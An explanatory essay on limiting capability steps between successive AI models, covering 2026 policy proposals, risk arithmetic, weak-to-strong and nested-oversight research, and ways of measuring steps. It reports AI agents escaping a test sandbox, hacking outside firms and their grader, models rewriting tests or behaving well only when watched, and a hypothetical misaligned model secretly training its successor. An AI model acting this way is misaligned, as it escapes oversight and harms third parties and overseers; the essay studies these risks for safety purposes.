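# Limiting how much more capable each new AI model is than the last

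## What a capability step is and what limiting it means

A capability step is the gain in ability from one artificial intelligence (AI) model to the next in a stated sequence, such as from a company's current best model to the successor it is training. A step limit is a rule that the next model may exceed a named earlier model by no more than a set amount. Such rules would mainly affect "frontier" developers, the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each company now largely decides for itself how big a step to attempt, and often learns how big the step was only after training the model.

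Some developers, researchers and lawmakers want to keep the increase in capability from one AI model to the next small. Developers test their safety methods on existing models, and the results are a better guide to a slightly more capable model than to a vastly more capable one. A limit could apply at several points in a model's life, and its effect depends on which one is chosen.

### The life of a model

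A model begins with pretraining. The developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well. A large run can occupy a data center for months, during which the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Before the run starts, a rule could cap the increase in computing over the previous run. During the run, the developer could stop at a checkpoint, compare it with an earlier model, and continue only if the gain so far is small enough.

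Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or proving a theorem, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Reinforcement learning can make the same pretrained model much more capable, so a rule that counts only pretraining would miss part of the capability step.

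In testing, the developer measures what the trained model can do. Testers look for dangerous skills and for misalignment, meaning behavior that serves goals the developers did not intend. Some testing happens during training, but no one can measure the whole step until training ends.

Companies often use a model internally before releasing it to the public, and some models are never released. Staff use the model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. A limit on this internal deployment could bar staff from using a model that is too much more capable than its predecessor, or make them wait before using it to help build a successor. A limit could also apply at public release. After release, companies update the model with more reinforcement learning, better tools and more computing time for each answer. One update may be minor, but a year of updates can add up to as large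 a step as a new model.

The earlier a limit applies, the more it depends on forecasts. Before pretraining there is no model to test, so the developer has to predict the model's capabilities from the computing power and methods it plans to use. At release the developer can measure the model, but by then staff may have used it for months and someone could have stolen its weights. A limit that applies only at release also lets a company release a series of slightly better models while its own staff use a far more capable one.

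Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed rules for several of these points in November 2026. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start to train or internally deploy a new frontier model, and the government could block training, internal deployment or commercial release. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports both ideas. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) adds that disputes over what to block seem unavoidable because risk assessment is so immature. Anthropic has already acted at the earliest point by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, according to a passage from Amodei reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The delay postponed Anthropic's next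 capability step but did not limit its size.

### Step limits, speed limits and ceilings

People often confuse step limits with two other kinds of rule, speed limits and ceilings. A speed limit restricts how much capability may grow in a given time, whatever the size of each step. A ceiling is a capability level that no model may exceed until its developer has met stated conditions, such as proving that its safeguards are adequate.

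The size of a capability step is different from the speed of progress. Both can be measured in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so a run that gets twice as much out of each operation counts double. Suppose a company's effective compute grows 16-fold in a year because it uses eight times as much computation and its algorithms become twice as efficient. The company could train one model in December with 16 times the effective compute of the last. Or it could train a model each quarter, each with twice the effective compute of the one before, and reach the same level, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The speed is the same on both plans, but the step is four doublings on the first and one doubling on the second. The second plan lets the company's researchers study models at two, four and eight times the old level before the company builds the one at 16.

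The table sets these two plans and two others against a sample rule of each kind.

| Plan for the year | Step limit: at most 2× the reference model | Speed limit: at most 16× a year | Ceiling: 8× today's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-fold step | Over | Within | Over |
| Four two-fold steps | Within | Within | Over at the fourth step |
| Six two-fold steps (64-fold in all) | Within | Over | Over at the fourth step |
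| One four-fold step | Over | Within | Within |

Each rule sorts the plans differently. The last row may be the least intuitive. It shows that a company can grow slowly, stay well under the ceiling and still take too big a step.

A step limit also needs a reference model, a fixed point to measure from. If a company could compare each new model with the one it had trained just before, it could make four doublings in quick succession, and the last model would be 16-fold above any model that anyone had examined carefully. The reference model therefore has to be an earlier model that has been through a full review.

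A step limit alone does little to slow a developer who can review quickly, so the length of the review matters a great deal. With a two-fold limit and a three-month review before each new step, a company can make at most four steps a year, which limits growth to 16-fold a year. If reviews take only a month, the same step limit permits twelve doublings a year, or 4,096-fold growth, though chips and money would run out long before that.

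Effective compute is a convenient unit for the example because successive increases can be multiplied together. But it measures what goes into a model, and doubling it does not double any particular skill. Other measures are based on the model's test results or its accuracy at predicting text.

### The basic case for small steps

Developers find many of a model's faults by working with it. Suppose a company's staff notice that their current model sometimes cheats on programming tasks by rewriting the tests it should pass. They retrain it, build a monitor that flags the trick, and check that both measures work on that model. If its successor is only a little more capable, it will probably cheat in similar ways, and the monitor will probably still catch it. A far more capable successor may cheat in ways that look nothing like the monitor's training examples, or recognize when it is being tested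 and behave well only then. Small steps are meant to keep each model close enough to the last that existing fixes still work and developers find any new fault while it is minor.

This argument depends on resemblance between models, but a better-known argument for restraint is about time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that safety work takes time and that developers need enough of it at each stage of AI development to make the next stage safe. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses the term "capability restraint" for both halting progress ("red-lighting") and approving further progress once it is safe enough ("green-lighting"). A step limit is mostly a form of green-lighting, because it works as a series of small approvals.

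Someone who accepts the basic case has reason to want both small steps and enough time between them. A company could spend a year studying one model and then build a successor so different that little of what it learned applies. It could also take tiny steps a week apart and never stop long enough to find a fault. The case also assumes that models close in capability behave similarly, which is an empirical question and may not always hold.

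### Why the question became pressing in 2026

AI now does much of the work of building its own successors. The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, reports that the AI model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's production systems, and that each engineer produces about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years ago. The far end of this trend is recursive self-improvement, in which each model designs and trains its successor without human involvement. Amodei describes a broad spectrum between that and today's routine help.

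Automating AI research can make capability steps larger even if nobody chooses larger ones. If a company keeps producing a model every quarter while its research runs twice as fast, capability doubles twice between models instead of once, so each step is four-fold rather than two-fold. When one model helps make the next, it may also pass on its faults. The Anthropic Institute, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, warns that today's rare misalignment could keep "growing more frequent but less understood."

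An accident in July 2026 made these worries concrete. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, Modal Labs and possibly other companies to try to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

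A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society may need the option to gain time, but that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

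Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that the signatories wanted tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. By August 2, the request had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026), including those of senior figures such as Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Another signatory, Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, commented that at the current pace, every couple of weeks would bring new models that significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment. By that description, capability steps are both frequent and large.

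In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the letter and called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing part in building the next generation. The second was that the OpenAI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei thought a swarm with the same misalignment and greater capabilities could have done catastrophic damage, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That forecast is his own judgment, and the essay's opening argument gives no calculation to support it. But his worry closely fits the basic case for small steps, since both concern a fault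 that did limited harm in one model and reappears, unrepaired, in a much stronger one.

Amodei also explained that he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive to any significant degree. Studying them for alignment risks, he said, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. The comparison with bacteria concerns how closely the models studied resemble the ones that pose the risks, but the remedy he proposes is more time. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a post in which Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier.

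### What the proposals of 2026 would limit

Most of the proposals that followed concern speed or ceilings, and few specify a step size. Amodei's September plan has three parts: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and on the rate of unchecked progress, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The second part is a speed limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and "pacing the frontier of AI" as separate principles for legislation. His proposed speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a significantly more capable model may help improve later ones. This would space the steps out but doesn't specify how much more capable each new model may be.

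The AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean control over *when* models above a given capability level get built. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the US government:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which amounts to a ceiling at the present level;
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (70%, say) and for published safety research (25%), which would slow progress by leaving little for new capabilities;
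- a cap on the models that may assist AI research, for example only those that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors.

None of the four options sets a size for the next step. The group comes closest when it says that companies may need contingency plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than they expected. A company could comply with the first three options up to the day it took such an unexpectedly large step.

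In OpenAI's proposal of November 30, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This amounts to a series of ceilings on capability, which is less like a step limit than it sounds. It would work as a step limit only if the ceilings were close together and a developer had to stop at each one for a full review. Otherwise, a company whose safeguards looked good enough on paper could pass several ceilings in a single training run.

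## When smaller steps make a new model safer to oversee

Splitting one large capability step into several small ones lowers the total risk only if large steps are disproportionately dangerous. If doubling a step's size exactly doubles its risk, the small steps together are as risky as the large one.

### The arithmetic of splitting a step

Suppose a developer wants a total gain of G, measured in doublings of effective compute (any unit works if gains in it add up). The 16-fold increase in the earlier example is four doublings, so G = 4. Assume a step of size g has a k × g^a chance of an alignment failure, meaning that the new model is misaligned in a way the developer's methods don't catch or fix. The constant k is the risk of a one-doubling step, and the exponent a sets how fast risk grows with step size. With a = 2, a step twice as large is four times as risky.

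If the developer takes n equal steps, each has size G/n, and the total risk is roughly the sum:

total risk ≈ n × k × (G/n)^a = k × G^a × n^(1−a)

When a is above 1, the exponent 1−a is negative, so taking more steps lowers the total. When a equals 1, the number of steps doesn't affect the total. When a is below 1, taking more steps raises it.

With a above 1, this formula favors endless tiny steps. But every new model also brings some risk that has nothing to do with the size of the step. Bad data can get into the training run, a reviewer can misread a test, or a thief can copy the new weights. If c is this fixed risk per step, the total becomes:

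total risk ≈ k × G^a × n^(1−a) + c × n

The first term shrinks as n grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the best number of steps:

n* = G × ((a−1) × k / c)^(1/a)

The table shows the total risk for G = 4, k = 1% and c = 0.5%. These values are illustrative, because no one has measured k, a or c for real models.

| Growth of risk with step size | One step | Four steps | Six steps | Sixteen steps |
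|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 4.5% | 6% | 7% | 12% |
| a = 1.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 6.3% | 10% |
| a = 2 | 16.5% | 6% | 5.7% | 9% |

With a = 2, the formula gives n* ≈ 5.7, so six steps are best, though four are nearly as good. Sixteen steps are worse because the fixed risk makes up eight of the nine percentage points of total risk. With a = 1, a single step is best. The fixed risk per step, c, matters as much as a does. If c were 5% instead of 0.5%, the total risk would be 24% for four steps and 21% for one, even with a = 2.

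The value of a is probably above 1 for some dangers and close to 1 for others. A monitor that learned to spot one model's tricks may cope with small variations but fail badly on large ones, which would put a above 1. But suppose a safeguard stops working at some unknown capability level. The chance that a step crosses that level is proportional to the step's length, so a = 1, and splitting the step doesn't make the crossing less likely unless the developer sees a warning on the way and stops.

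The formula also assumes that a full review follows each step and brings the developer's safety methods up to date. Without the reviews, a series of small steps is about as risky as one big step.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In related experiments, researchers have tested how much the gap between two models matters when the weaker one supervises the stronger one's training, and whether models of intermediate size help. The best-known experiments are in OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a weak model as a stand-in for the people.

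They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find its ceiling. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. If the student only copied its supervisor, the PGR would be zero.

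The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining computation. Burns and colleagues used 22 language benchmarks, a set of chess puzzles, and a task called reward modeling, in which the model predicts which of several chatbot answers people will prefer. Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the effect of the difference in size varied by task. On the language benchmarks, larger students had a higher PGR, often over 50%. In chess, the PGR could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors and fell as the student grew. In reward modeling, it was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the models were close in size.

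Burns and colleagues then tried a chain of models in chess. The smallest model labeled examples for a somewhat larger one, which labeled examples for the next, with two intermediate sizes before the final student. The chain recovered more of the gap than direct training did, especially for the largest students. In preliminary experiments, it brought only small improvements on the language benchmarks and none in reward modeling. These results fit the arithmetic fairly well, because large gaps did the most damage in chess and the size of the gap mattered less in the other two settings.

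However, a better training method can achieve as much as several small steps, at least on some tasks. In the same work, the researchers changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even when those answers differed from the labels. Across the largest gap on the language benchmarks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% without any intermediate models.

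These experiments measure whether a student can perform a task, and none of the students was trying to mislead its supervisor. Burns and colleagues also warn that their results may be too optimistic. Their models were pretrained on a great deal of human-level work, whereas a superhuman model would have few examples of superhuman work to learn from. It might also imitate human supervisors' errors more easily.

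*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) later repeated the experiment with open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original language tasks. It proposes that the gains come from complementary knowledge, meaning that the supervisor and the student each have knowledge the other lacks. If that explanation is right, a model that closely resembles its predecessor is more likely to share its blind spots, so it has less to learn from the predecessor, which may also miss the faults they share. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and to the training objective, and warns against training the strong model too long on weak labels.

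Other recent work tries to cross the gap in one step. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that estimates, before training starts, which of the weak model's labels to trust, and criticizes many earlier methods for needing several teachers or complicated multi-step procedures. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had first spent a week tuning existing methods on a chat preference task and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

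The agents worked with two small models, with half a billion and four billion parameters. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they drew out the larger model's own judgments poorly. Whatever the cause, a method that closed the gap for one pair of models did almost nothing for another, which is a good reason to retest safety methods after every step.

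### How many links an oversight chain should have

A weaker model can also watch over a stronger one without training it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat this as a contest between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to get something past it. They use Elo ratings, which chess players know as a measure of skill based on past results. If the overseer has rating E_o and the stronger model has rating E_m, the overseer wins with probability:

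p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_m − E_o)/400))

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind, and about 91% when it is 400 points ahead. Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, and both depend on its general ability. In the simplest version, a rating stays flat until the model is able enough to play the game, then rises in a straight line as ability increases, and levels off when further ability no longer helps.

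In "nested" oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the chance that the whole process succeeds is the product of the chances for each step. Adding steps makes each one easier for the overseer but creates more points where oversight can fail.

Whether splitting a capability gap into smaller steps makes oversight more likely to succeed depends on whether overseeing is easier than evading oversight. Suppose the gap in general ability is 400 points, and a model's ratings for overseeing and evading both rise one point for each point of ability. If every model is 800 points better at overseeing than at evading, a single link succeeds 91% of the time, and two links both succeed 94% of the time. If models are equally good at both, the chance that every link succeeds is 9% with one link,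 under 6% with two, and under 2% with four.

The best number of links has a simple form when the overseer's advantage, h, is large. The chance that a link of size g fails is then close to 10^((g−h)/400). Even a link of almost no size can fail, so this formula has its own version of the fixed risk c. For a total gap D split into n links, the total risk is about n × 10^((D/n−h)/400), which is smallest at:

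n* = D × ln(10) / 400

That is one link for about every 174 Elo points. Engels and colleagues prove that the best number of links approaches this value as the overseer's advantage grows, and approaches one as the overseer's disadvantage grows. The second result doesn't justify a big leap, because the single link will probably fail too. A developer in that position needs a better overseer before it builds the stronger model.

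To get realistic ratings, the researchers had language models play four games: the party game Mafia, a debate before a judge, a hunt for flaws planted in computer code, and a simulated escape attempt. With the best number of links for each game, the estimated chance of successful oversight across a 400-point rating gap was 51.7% for the debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the planted flaws and 9.4% for the escape. A judge who picks at random is right half the time, so even the debate figure is hardly better than guessing. The estimates fall further for stronger systems.

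The game with planted flaws also shows that the best number of links can change as models become more capable. As general ability rose, models' success at planting flaws grew faster than their success at finding them. Two links gave the best odds for moderately capable models, but with stronger ones the overseer lost its advantage and a single link was best. So a step size that suited past generations may be wrong for the next.

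I wouldn't — 

that is the sensible reply to anyone who wants to use these percentages as forecasts. Engels and colleagues tested only single links and multiplied the results, which assumes that a failure in one link makes a failure in the next no more likely. They also told the models to act as adversaries, in games much simpler than real oversight. The formula for the trade-off is more useful than the numbers.

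They also point out that the risk recurs as long as development continues. If each round has a chance p of failure, the chance of getting through r rounds without one is (1−p)^r. In the illustrative table, a round of four doublings carries a 5.7% risk when taken in six small steps and a 16.5% risk when taken in one large step. The chance of having avoided failure falls below 50% after about 12 rounds with small steps and after about four with large ones.

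### Gradual progress can still end in sudden danger

These formulas count all failures alike, but a developer can repair only some of them. Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), considers the first moment at which an AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Before that moment, people are safe because the AI would fail. Afterwards, their safety depends on its motives, and they may not know that the moment has passed. However small the steps between models are, one model will be the first with this ability.

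Steady improvement in a skill can also suddenly change what a model can accomplish. Suppose a harmful plan has ten stages that must all succeed. A model that completes each stage 50% of the time will complete the whole plan about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per stage, it will succeed 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. The last improvement would look modest on a test of individual stages.

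*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* goes further, arguing that small gains in intelligence may have very large effects near the level of the best human scientists. Its main evidence is that Einstein achieved far more than other leading physicists, though his brain was not radically different in design. The essay urges developers to stop and audit a model if its performance rises unusually fast in training, and to scale up slowly after that. The evidence is thin, though. Commenters replied that Einstein may have stood out because he reached the open problems first, and that evolution never tuned human brains for abstract physics, whereas developers already tune AI models for abstract reasoning.

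Carlsmith also describes cases in which many AI agents could take over by working together, or could disempower people by seeking power separately at about the same time. This risk depends partly on how many agents are in use and how much people rely on them. Both can grow quickly even when a limit keeps each new model only slightly better than the last.

### Faults can pass from one model to the next

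Multiplying or adding up the risks of separate steps also assumes that no step inherits faults from the one before. But developers use one model's output to train the next, and this can pass faults on. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports experiments that repeatedly trained a safe model on its own safe answers, while giving it an additional harmless cue. The model from each round became the teacher for the next. Over successive rounds, the model grew more misaligned across a varied set of harmful requests. The same happened when feedback from a simulated, well-meaning user replaced the cue. No single round of training data would have alarmed a reviewer looking for harmful content.

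A model can even pass on a fault through data that has nothing to do with it. In "subliminal learning," which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025, a teacher model with some trait, such as a love of cats, generates unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes picks up the love of cats. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that this happens most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. This weakens the case for small steps, because a model and its slightly improved successor often share an origin. But the effect may be narrower than it looks, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights.

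A misaligned model could also pass on its goals deliberately. If a company's staff rely on it to build and check its successor, it could train the successor to share its goals while hiding the evidence. Even a model that couldn't take over could do this and leave the takeover to a more capable descendant. One undetected failure would then make every later model misaligned.

Slow drift is hard to see if reviewers compare each model only with the one before. Suppose each model in a series gives bad answers to 1% more of the questions on a safety test than its predecessor did, and reviewers raise the alarm at a 3% difference. Ten models later, the score is ten points worse, but reviewers have never raised the alarm. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for safeguarding models that improve themselves, measures drift from the first model in the series for this reason. Under a step limit, the latest fully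 reviewed model may be the right reference for capability, but reviewers should compare behavior with much older models too.

### More chances to notice and stop

Defenders of gradual development argue that small steps give people more chances to catch a fault before it becomes disastrous. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, says "we can fail at it many times and still be OK." Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that he bases this partly on how slowly models improve during training and how smooth progress has been, so his optimism depends on capability steps staying small. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, similarly argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve.

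*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) argues that developers could first build an AI they can trust with research tasks that take a human expert a year. That AI would build a successor they can trust with two-year tasks, and so on, so that no system ever has to align one vastly smarter than itself. The essay answers the objection that this only divides one dangerous leap into many pieces by arguing that the capacity for oversight grows along with the models. For example, many one-year agents could together grade the work of one two-year agent, or test it on questions whose answers only they have.

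Critics in the comments replied that the plan assumes the hardest part, a first AI that deserves trust. One recalled an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand fooled the people grading it by only appearing to hold a ball. A model's arguments for its own safety plan could fool graders in the same way.

How much the extra reviews help depends on why a review misses a fault. If each review has a 30% chance of catching a certain fault, one review misses it 70% of the time, and four independent reviews all miss it only 24% of the time. But if the model behaves well because it recognizes the tests, and every review uses the same tests, the fourth review will probably miss what the first missed. Small steps help most when reviewers vary their methods and when faults appear in a mild form first.

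Faults may stop appearing in mild form once models surpass the people who check them. Leike told Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, expects many methods to start breaking down when models are far beyond human ability. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned, but he too sees overseeing smarter-than-human systems as the crucial untested problem.

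Carlsmith answers that people sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practicing where mistakes do little harm. This works only if the practice is close enough to the real thing, which it wouldn't be if a model deliberately behaved well during tests. The developer also has to act on what it learns. If a company always goes on to the next model whatever the review finds, it takes on the fixed risk of every extra step and gets little in return.

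## How the size of a step is measured

Limiting the size of a step requires measuring it, which a developer can do in several ways. It can count the computation that goes into a model, with or without an adjustment for better algorithms. It can measure how well the model predicts text after pretraining. Or it can test the finished model and combine the results into a single score, or use them to estimate the length of the tasks the model can complete. These methods often give different answers about which of two steps is larger.

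Companies usually want a new model to look strong. A step limit gives them a reason to cheat by making the new model look weaker than it is, or the reference model stronger, because either makes the step look smaller.

### Counting computation

Raw training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For pretraining, a common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

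The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model learns to predict. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The developer knows this figure before the run starts, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run.

OpenAI has numbered its models by compute. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a talk by the team behind that model, quotes a team member as saying that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a 100-fold increase in compute. By that convention, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is about ten-fold, since two ten-fold increases make a 100-fold increase.

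Raw compute leaves out everything that makes an operation more productive, such as better algorithms and cleaner data, so a company under a raw-compute limit could keep its operation count flat and still take a large step. It could also have another model write the training data, leaving much of the work uncounted. If the rule covers only pretraining, the company could shift effort to reinforcement learning.

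Effective compute corrects for better algorithms. Researchers train small models with the old and new recipes and compare how much computation each needs to reach the same loss. If the new recipe needs half as much, it has a "compute multiplier" of 2, and each operation counts double. The correction matters more as AI takes over AI research. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Speaking in a personal capacity, the staff member says much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency gains rather than more computation.

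But the multiplier is an estimate from small runs, and an improvement that doubles efficiency in a small model may do more or less in a large one. A company that wanted a small multiplier could choose the comparison in which its new recipe gained least. The multiplier is also based on losses after pretraining, so a better method of reinforcement learning doesn't raise it.

### How to calculate loss and perplexity

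Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calculates it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results.

Suppose a test text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30. They add up to about 4.6, so the loss is 4.6 / 4 = 1.15. The lower the probability the model gave a token, the more that token adds to the loss.

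Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here e^1.15 ≈ 3.2. The model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report the "log-perplexity," which is the same as the loss.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case for using this number to compare companies. It argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, to compress) a very large body of data. If so, the best way to follow progress is to measure how well the model predicts. Loss is also practical to use because it doesn't run up against a maximum, as test scores do, and developers can forecast it from smaller runs before they start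 a large one.

### The losses OpenAI published

Pachocki's post, dated November 22, 2026, includes losses that companies normally keep secret. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and were measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI knows this code isn't on the internet, so a model can't have memorized it from there. The table lists the losses reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with the equivalent perplexity and typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token.

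| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

These small differences compound over a text. A drop of 0.15 per token, from GPT-4 to the mathematics model, makes the correct continuation of 100 tokens about 3.3 million times more probable (e^15). The drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 makes it about 3,000 times more probable.

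Still, no one can tell from this what a loss drop of 0.15 will mean in practice. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the curve. A rule could limit each step to a loss drop of 0.05, but no one could say beforehand which capabilities would come with the next step.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the data, fits two straight lines to the curve. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The drop from GPT-4 to the mathematics model would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

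Some of this shape may come from the way OpenAI measured it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised this worry. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls it possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons of their loss. Suppose the total surprise of a file, which is the sum of all the negative logarithms, is 1,000. The loss is 0.91 if the old tokenizer cuts the file into 1,100 tokens, but 1.00 if the new one makes longer tokens and cuts it into 1,000, even though the model predicts the file equally well. That shift is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A careful comparison therefore divides the total surprise by the length of the text in characters or bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

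A real break could also have a mundane explanation. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then used computing power that was already available. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that any other explanation should have to be more convincing. If gw is right, the break shows an overhang and is a good example of a large step after a period of apparent calm.

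### Combining many tests into one index

An alternative to measuring loss is to test what the finished model can do, but a single test soon stops being useful. The newsletter Understanding AI follows the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so it is hard to score much above 93% honestly. On MMLU alone, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 was less than four points, and any later step would look even smaller.

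A capability index gets around this by joining many tests on one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to compare students who took different papers. In its standard form, the theory predicts a model's score on a test from the model's capability C, the test's difficulty D, and a number s for how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones:

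expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the known scores. With s = 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and one more unit of capability raises that to 73%. But if the model is already three units above the test, another unit only raises its score from 95% to 98%. The index counts both gains as one unit, and harder tests show whether the second gain is real. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, explains that a model doesn't need to take every test, because other models that took overlapping sets of tests connect them.

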